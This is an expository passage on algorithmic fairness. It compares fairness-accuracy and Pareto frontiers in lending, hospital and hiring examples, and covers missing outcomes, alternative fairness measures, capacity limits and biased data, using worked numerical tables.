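When outcomes are observed for only some people, estimating the fairness-accuracy frontier requires assuming that, among people with the same recorded attributes, those with observed outcomes are no different on average from those without. Each kind of person must also have had some chance of being selected. If a bank lent to one in four applicants with a certain profile, a researcher can count each of those borrowers four times, so that they also represent the three who were turned away. With this weighting, Liu and colleagues can estimate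 the whole frontier for any loss function and test whether an existing algorithm has a better alternative. They also propose a test of whether the fairness-accuracy frontier coincides with the Pareto frontier. When fairness means a small gap in errors between groups, this test is nearly the same as a test for group balance.

The assumption fails if loan officers act on things they didn't record, such as an applicant's explanation for a missed payment. Suppose they approve 50 of 100 applicants with the same profile, and 45 of the 50 repay. The weighting implies that 90 of the 100 would have repaid. If only 60% of the rejected applicants would have repaid, the true number is 75. The officers may also be better at judging Red applicants than Blue ones. The error in the estimates would then differ between the groups, and could make balanced inputs look skewed or skewed inputs look balanced.

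Without the assumption, each group's error is uncertain by as much as the share of its outcomes that are missing. If a tenth of the outcomes are missing in each group, the gap between the groups' errors under a given rule is uncertain by 20 percentage points. That is enough to leave the classification in doubt for inputs like those in example B, where the gap at the Blue-optimal point is only ten points.

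Liu and colleagues can still show in some cases that a better algorithm exists. They consider yes-or-no outcomes, count every wrong decision as equally bad, and measure unfairness by the difference between the groups' rates of positive decisions. The bank can observe those rates without knowing who would have repaid, so the missing outcomes affect only the estimate of accuracy.

One method for comparing the current algorithm with a rival assumes that the current algorithm's decision was right for every person whose outcome is missing. This favors the current algorithm as much as possible, because the missing outcomes count equally for both algorithms where they agree and against the rival where they disagree. If the rival is still more accurate for both groups, it must be more accurate whatever the missing outcomes really were.

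Suppose the current algorithm rejects everybody with a certain profile. Loan officers used to lend to 80 of every 100 such applicants, and 70 repaid. Even if the other 20 would all have defaulted, the current algorithm is wrong about 70 applicants, while an alternative that approves everybody is wrong about 30. Now suppose the officers lent to only 40, and 35 repaid. The repayment rate among borrowers is the same, but if the other 60 would all have defaulted, the alternative is wrong about 65 applicants and the current algorithm about 35. The bank can be sure that approving everybody is more accurate only if the borrowers who repaid make up more than half of all applicants with the profile, including those it turned away.

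When a guaranteed improvement exists, Liu and colleagues construct an algorithm that delivers it for both groups without widening the difference in positive decisions. The algorithm maximizes the smallest improvement that either group could see, and it doesn't use group identity. Finding it requires searching over only two numbers. If no rival passed the test, the current algorithm would be on the frontier for at least one way of filling in the missing outcomes, which is much weaker than showing that it is on the frontier.

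This could help a worker or borrower who has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, because the other side couldn't dismiss the evidence just because some outcomes are missing. It doesn't establish whether the inputs are group-balanced, since that depends on the gap in errors. The method requires observed outcomes of both kinds, such as repayments and defaults, for nearly every profile. If a bank has always rejected people with a certain profile, it can't tell from its own records how many would have repaid.

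## Does the result survive other definitions of fairness and more realistic settings?

The theorem requires a convex feasible set and a measure of fairness that depends only on the two groups' errors. It still holds under changes that preserve both conditions, such as comparing errors by their ratio, but fails when fairness depends on something else, such as how often each group gets the job.

### Ratios and group-specific losses

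A regulator may care more about the ratio of Blue's error to Red's than about the difference between them. Liang and colleagues allow for this by replacing the gap |r − b| with |φ(r) − φ(b)|, where φ is any continuous, strictly increasing function. If φ is the logarithm, fairness depends on the ratio of the errors.

The classification doesn't change, because it depends only on which group has the lower error at each group's optimal point. With balanced inputs, the frontier doesn't change either. With skewed inputs, the frontier keeps its form but may end at a different point. Liang and colleagues prove that this frontier can only grow if φ is concave, like the logarithm, and can only shrink if φ is convex.

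To see why, suppose Blue has the higher error, and a step raises Red's error by one point and Blue's by s points. The step narrows the difference only if s is below 1, but it narrows the ratio whenever s is below b/r, the current ratio of Blue's error to Red's, which is more than 1. In example B, both measures lead to (0.362, 0.362) because the errors can be made equal.

Measuring fairness by the ratio of the groups' errors instead of the difference matters a lot when the gap can't be closed. In the earlier example with medical costs, every algorithm gave Blue an error 0.5 higher than Red's, so the frontier was the single point (1, 1.5). But raising the errors to 2 and 2.5 lowers the ratio from 1.5 to 1.25, so every feasible point is on the frontier when fairness is measured by ratios. A hospital could then report progress on fairness just by increasing both groups' errors by the same amount.

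The theorem also allows the loss to depend on a person's group, so it covers some well-known fairness criteria. A group's false-positive rate is the share of its healthy members whom the hospital treats. The group's error equals this rate when the loss is 1/P(Y = 0 | G) for an unnecessary treatment and zero otherwise, where P(Y = 0 | G) is the healthy share of the patient's group. A similar loss gives the false-negative rate.

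But the designer then measures accuracy by false positives too. Treating nobody gives both groups a rate of zero, so the frontier is a single, useless point. A more informative loss adds each group's false-positive rate to its false-negative rate. In example B, this gives (0.40, 0.91) at the Red-optimal point and (0.47, 0.69) at the Blue-optimal point, so the inputs are still skewed towards Red.

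A stricter criterion, equalized odds, requires the groups to have the same treatment rate among the sick and the same treatment rate among the healthy. Liang and colleagues can represent only a relaxed version, which averages the differences between the groups over the possible outcomes. If half of all patients need treatment, that average could be zero even if Red patients were treated ten percentage points more often than the other group among the sick and ten points less often among the healthy.

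The theorem also holds for random mixtures of simple rules, but it can fail if the designer can't mix them. Suppose a hospital has only three rules, whose errors for the two groups are (0.10, 0.40), (0.40, 0.10) and (0.45, 0.45). Each group has the lower error under the rule that is best for it, but an egalitarian would choose the third rule because its errors are equal, even though it is worse for both groups than the first. If the hospital could toss a coin to choose between the first two rules, both groups' errors would be 0.25.

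Patients may object to such lotteries. Liu and colleagues show that a designer who is allowed to use any function of the inputs doesn't need lotteries if the inputs' distribution is smooth enough. Every point on the boundary of the feasible set then comes from a rule that gives each patient a definite decision.

### When accuracy and fairness use different losses

A single loss function suits medical decisions because the hospital and the patient both want the right diagnosis. In hiring, an employer wants suitable people, but applicants want the job whether or not they are suitable. Regulators therefore often compare employers' selection rates across groups, while employers measure accuracy by wrong decisions.

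The two errors then no longer determine the gap, since two rules can have the same errors but different selection rates. The old classification also no longer shows whether fairness and accuracy conflict. In examples A and B, each input value is equally common in both groups, so any rule selects the same share of each group. Every rule is therefore perfectly fair by this measure, and the skew in example B gives no reason to accept more errors.

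In a new example, an employer decides whom to interview after seeing one of three types of CV.

| CV type | Share of Red | Share of Blue | Suitable among Red | Suitable among Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 60% | 10% |

The first four rules in the next table are the corners of the Pareto frontier. The last column gives Red's interview rate minus Blue's.

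| Types interviewed | Red's error | Blue's error | Difference in interview rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 (best for Red) | 22% | 90% | +20 points |
| 1 | 30% | 58% | +20 points |
| 1 and 2 | 46% | 26% | 0 |
| 2 (best for Blue) | 78% | 10% | −20 points |
| All | 38% | 58% | 0 |

Red applicants get interviews at a higher rate under Red's best rule, and Blue applicants do under Blue's, so the two optimal points lie on opposite sides of the plane where interview rates are equal. The inputs are also strictly balanced in the original sense. Yet the fairness-accuracy frontier includes interviewing everybody, which is Pareto-dominated because interviewing only type 1 gives Blue the same error and Red a lower one. But interviewing only type 1 gives Red applicants interviews at twice Blue's rate. No rule with equal interview rates has a Red error below 38%, so a designer who insists on equal rates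 and cares mostly about Red's error would interview everybody.

This can happen because the employer has several ways to trade accuracy between the groups, and the most accurate trade isn't the fairest. Dropping type 3 lowers Blue's error by four points for each point it adds to Red's. Adding type 2 lowers Blue's error by only two points for each point it adds to Red's, but it also equalises the interview rates. With a single loss function, the change in the gap follows from the changes in the two errors, so the designer never has to choose between a more accurate trade and a fairer one.

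#### Conditions for the two frontiers to coincide

In their online appendix, Liang and colleagues assign each pair of errors the smallest gap that any algorithm with those errors can achieve. Among the algorithms with the smallest gap of all, they keep the pairs of errors that no other such algorithm Pareto-dominates. Inputs are balanced in the generalised sense if all these pairs lie on the ordinary Pareto frontier. In the CV example, the pairs run from (46%, 26%) to (38%, 58%), and only the first is on the Pareto frontier, so the inputs are not balanced in this sense.

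It also fails when there is a single yes-or-no input and the best rule for both groups is to follow that input. In the earlier example where more Red than Blue patients had a shadow on a scan, the hospital can equalise treatment rates only by ignoring the scan.

Generalised balance, as stated in the 2024 appendix, is too weak to guarantee that the two frontiers coincide, although the appendix presents it as sufficient. Suppose the three CV types make up 30%, 30% and 40% of Red applicants and 10%, 20% and 70% of Blue applicants. The shares of applicants of each type who are suitable are 70%, 65% and 10% for Red and 30%, 30% and 10% for Blue.

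| Types interviewed | Red's error | Blue's error | Difference in interview rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5% | 16% | 0 |
| 1 | 32.5% | 20% | +20 points |
| 2 | 35.5% | 24% | +10 points |

The condition holds because interviewing nobody is on the Pareto frontier and every other rule with equal interview rates makes more errors about both groups. But interviewing only type 2 is also on the fairness-accuracy frontier, because no other rule with a difference of ten points or less gets Red's error down to 35.5%. Interviewing only type 1 is more accurate for both groups, so the fairness-accuracy frontier contains a Pareto-dominated point. The condition doesn't rule this out because it covers only the fairest rules, and interviewing only type 2 is slightly less fair.

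Liu and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for the Pareto frontier and the fairness-accuracy frontier to coincide when the inputs have a smooth enough distribution. They add the fairness gap as a third coordinate, which makes the feasible set a three-dimensional solid. The Pareto frontier is a curve on the solid's surface, while the fairness-accuracy frontier can be a patch of that surface. The two coincide if and only if every point on the fairness-accuracy frontier is the best choice for some designer who weighs the two errors and ignores the gap.

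If the body also has no corners or sharp edges, this is possible only when every point on the Pareto frontier is already perfectly fair. Suppose some Pareto-optimal rule leaves a ten-point difference in interview rates. The weighted error is at its minimum there, so a small change to the rule, of size t, raises that error roughly in proportion to t² but can narrow the difference in proportion to t. The first steps towards equality therefore add very little error, and a designer who cares even slightly about equal rates would take them, even though they lead off the Pareto frontier.

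This doesn't contradict the theorem for a single loss, where the two errors fix the third coordinate. The feasible set is then a flat sheet instead of a solid body, and its rim is a sharp edge. Kinks can also make the frontiers coincide when there are two losses, even if every algorithm favours the same group. Without kinks, the frontiers may differ even if the two group-optimal points are perfectly fair, because the rules between them may not be.

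With finely measured inputs and a separate measure of fairness, a designer should therefore expect the two frontiers to differ. Even if the inputs are balanced in the original sense, fairness could be a reason to choose Pareto-dominated predictions. The amount of accuracy at stake can be very small.

#### What experiments with separate measures have found

Experiments suggest that the loss of accuracy varies widely between data sets. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) estimated that halving the dependence of decisions on group membership reduced its methods' accuracy by nearly 33% on COMPAS data but only 2% on Adult, a standard data set for predicting income. These figures measure overall accuracy, so they don't show whether accuracy fell for both groups.

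*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) did track losses by group. It trained logistic regressions on three samples of US employment data and added a penalty for individual unfairness, which means treating similar people differently. In all three samples, the penalty moved the models well away from the Pareto frontier of group losses. The paper treats this as inefficiency, but a designer who values individual fairness for its own sake might accept it. The theorems above don't apply directly, because individual fairness isn't a gap between two groups.

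Such results may also reflect the training method more than the data. Chai, Lu and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier* that researchers have often observed these trade-offs but rarely worked out the best achievable ones.

### Limited places, more groups and more decisions

Liang and colleagues model constraints such as a university's fixed number of places or a hospital programme's budget as a limit on the share of people who get a positive decision. The limit removes part of the feasible set but leaves the rest convex, so the theorem applies to what remains.

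However, the limit can change whether the inputs are balanced or skewed. Suppose the hospital in example B can treat only a third of its patients. Red's best rule still treats value 1 and gives errors of (0.200, 0.467). Blue's best rule can no longer treat both value 1 and value 3, so it treats only value 3 and gives errors of (0.533, 0.400). Blue now has the lower error at its own optimal point, so the inputs are balanced instead of skewed. Even so, the lowest equal error rises from 0.362 to 0.422.

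Capacity also matters when the algorithm can use group identity. In that case, the frontier is a horizontal or vertical line if capacity is unlimited. With a limit, giving a Red patient a place may mean denying one to a Blue patient, and Liang and colleagues note that the frontier may no longer be such a line. Their proofs about banning inputs rely on the frontier having that shape, so the results don't automatically apply to admissions with limited places.

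Liang and colleagues expect their main theorem to hold qualitatively for more than two groups, but they don't prove it. For this case, they suggest counting a change as fairer if each group's error moves closer to the average of all the groups' errors, or at least no further from it. They say that their result on which outcomes a designer can achieve by controlling the inputs extends to any finite number of groups.

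The suggested definition has a drawback. Suppose three groups have errors of 10%, 28% and 52%, and a new algorithm reduces the last to 34% without changing the others. No group is worse off, and the gap between the highest and lowest errors shrinks from 42 points to 24. But the average falls from 30% to 24%, so the middle group is now four points from it instead of two, and the new algorithm doesn't dominate the old one. It would under another definition, such as the gap between the highest and lowest errors, so the frontier would depend on which definition the designer adopted.

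If the designer chooses the algorithm, the results about the frontier hold for any finite number of possible decisions, not just two. For example, a hospital might send patients home, to a ward or to intensive care.

The result about controlling just the inputs has been proved only when there are two possible decisions. In that case, comparing the designer's rule with treating everybody and treating nobody is enough. With three possible decisions, the hospital could move everybody marked "ward" to intensive care and still follow the other messages. This may be better for the hospital than following the designer's rule, even if that rule is better than having no information.

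The person who chooses the algorithm may also be prejudiced. Liang and colleagues consider an agent who wants Blue's error to be high. They judge balance by the outcomes the designer can still get this agent to choose. If the inputs are strictly balanced in that sense, banning the use of group identity when garbling the data still hurts every designer. Liang and colleagues leave open what happens if the agent also cares about fairness or if the designer doesn't know the agent's preferences.

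### Assumptions that can mislead in practice

Past bias in the recorded outcomes can change both the frontier and the classification of the inputs. Suppose that in example B, 90% of Blue patients with value 2 need treatment, but doctors have recorded only a third of these cases, which gives the 30% in the data. The true best rule for Blue is then to treat everybody, which gives errors of 0.500 for Red and 0.267 for Blue. The inputs are actually strictly balanced, although the records make them look skewed towards Red.

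If the records are correct but the outcomes reflect past injustice, as may be true of crime rates, the frontier and the classification are still correct, and only their interpretation changes.

The model already takes bias in the inputs into account. Liang and colleagues give the example of test scores that richer students can raise through better preparation. Suppose preparation adds 50 points to every rich student's score, and the two groups are otherwise identical. Once the designer allows for the 50 points, the scores are equally informative about both groups, so the groups' lowest errors are equal and the inputs are balanced. But a single cut-off for everybody would still favour the rich students, so group balance is no evidence that the inputs are fair.

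The model also assumes that the people in the data resemble the people whom the algorithm will serve. If they don't, both the frontier and the classification can change, even when the inputs mean the same as before. Suppose a second hospital uses the algorithm in example B. There, 60% of Red patients have value 3, instead of a third, and 20% have each of the other values, while Blue patients are as before. Blue's best rule now gives Red an error of 0.360 and Blue an error of 0.333. Red's best rule still gives Red the lower error, so inputs that were skewed in the first hospital are balanced in the second.

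An algorithm's decisions can also change the population or the data that later algorithms learn from. Liang and colleagues leave such feedback to future work. It can change the future frontier, but it doesn't invalidate the current classification if the current data are sound. For example, a bank that lends to few Blue applicants gives them few chances to build a credit history, so its inputs may remain less informative about Blue. A rule that slightly reduces accuracy now could improve the later options for both groups. The frontier for a single period leaves out that benefit, so it isn't enough to determine whether the rule is worthwhile.

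Finally, the model takes the groups as given, and dividing the same people differently can change both the classification and the frontier. The near-balance between women and men in the diabetes data does not show how older and younger patients would compare. Broad groups can also hide large differences within them. Suppose an algorithm is wrong about 10% of young Red patients and 50% of old ones, and there are equal numbers of each. Red's error is then 30%, and if Blue's error is also 30%, the algorithm would count as perfectly fair.
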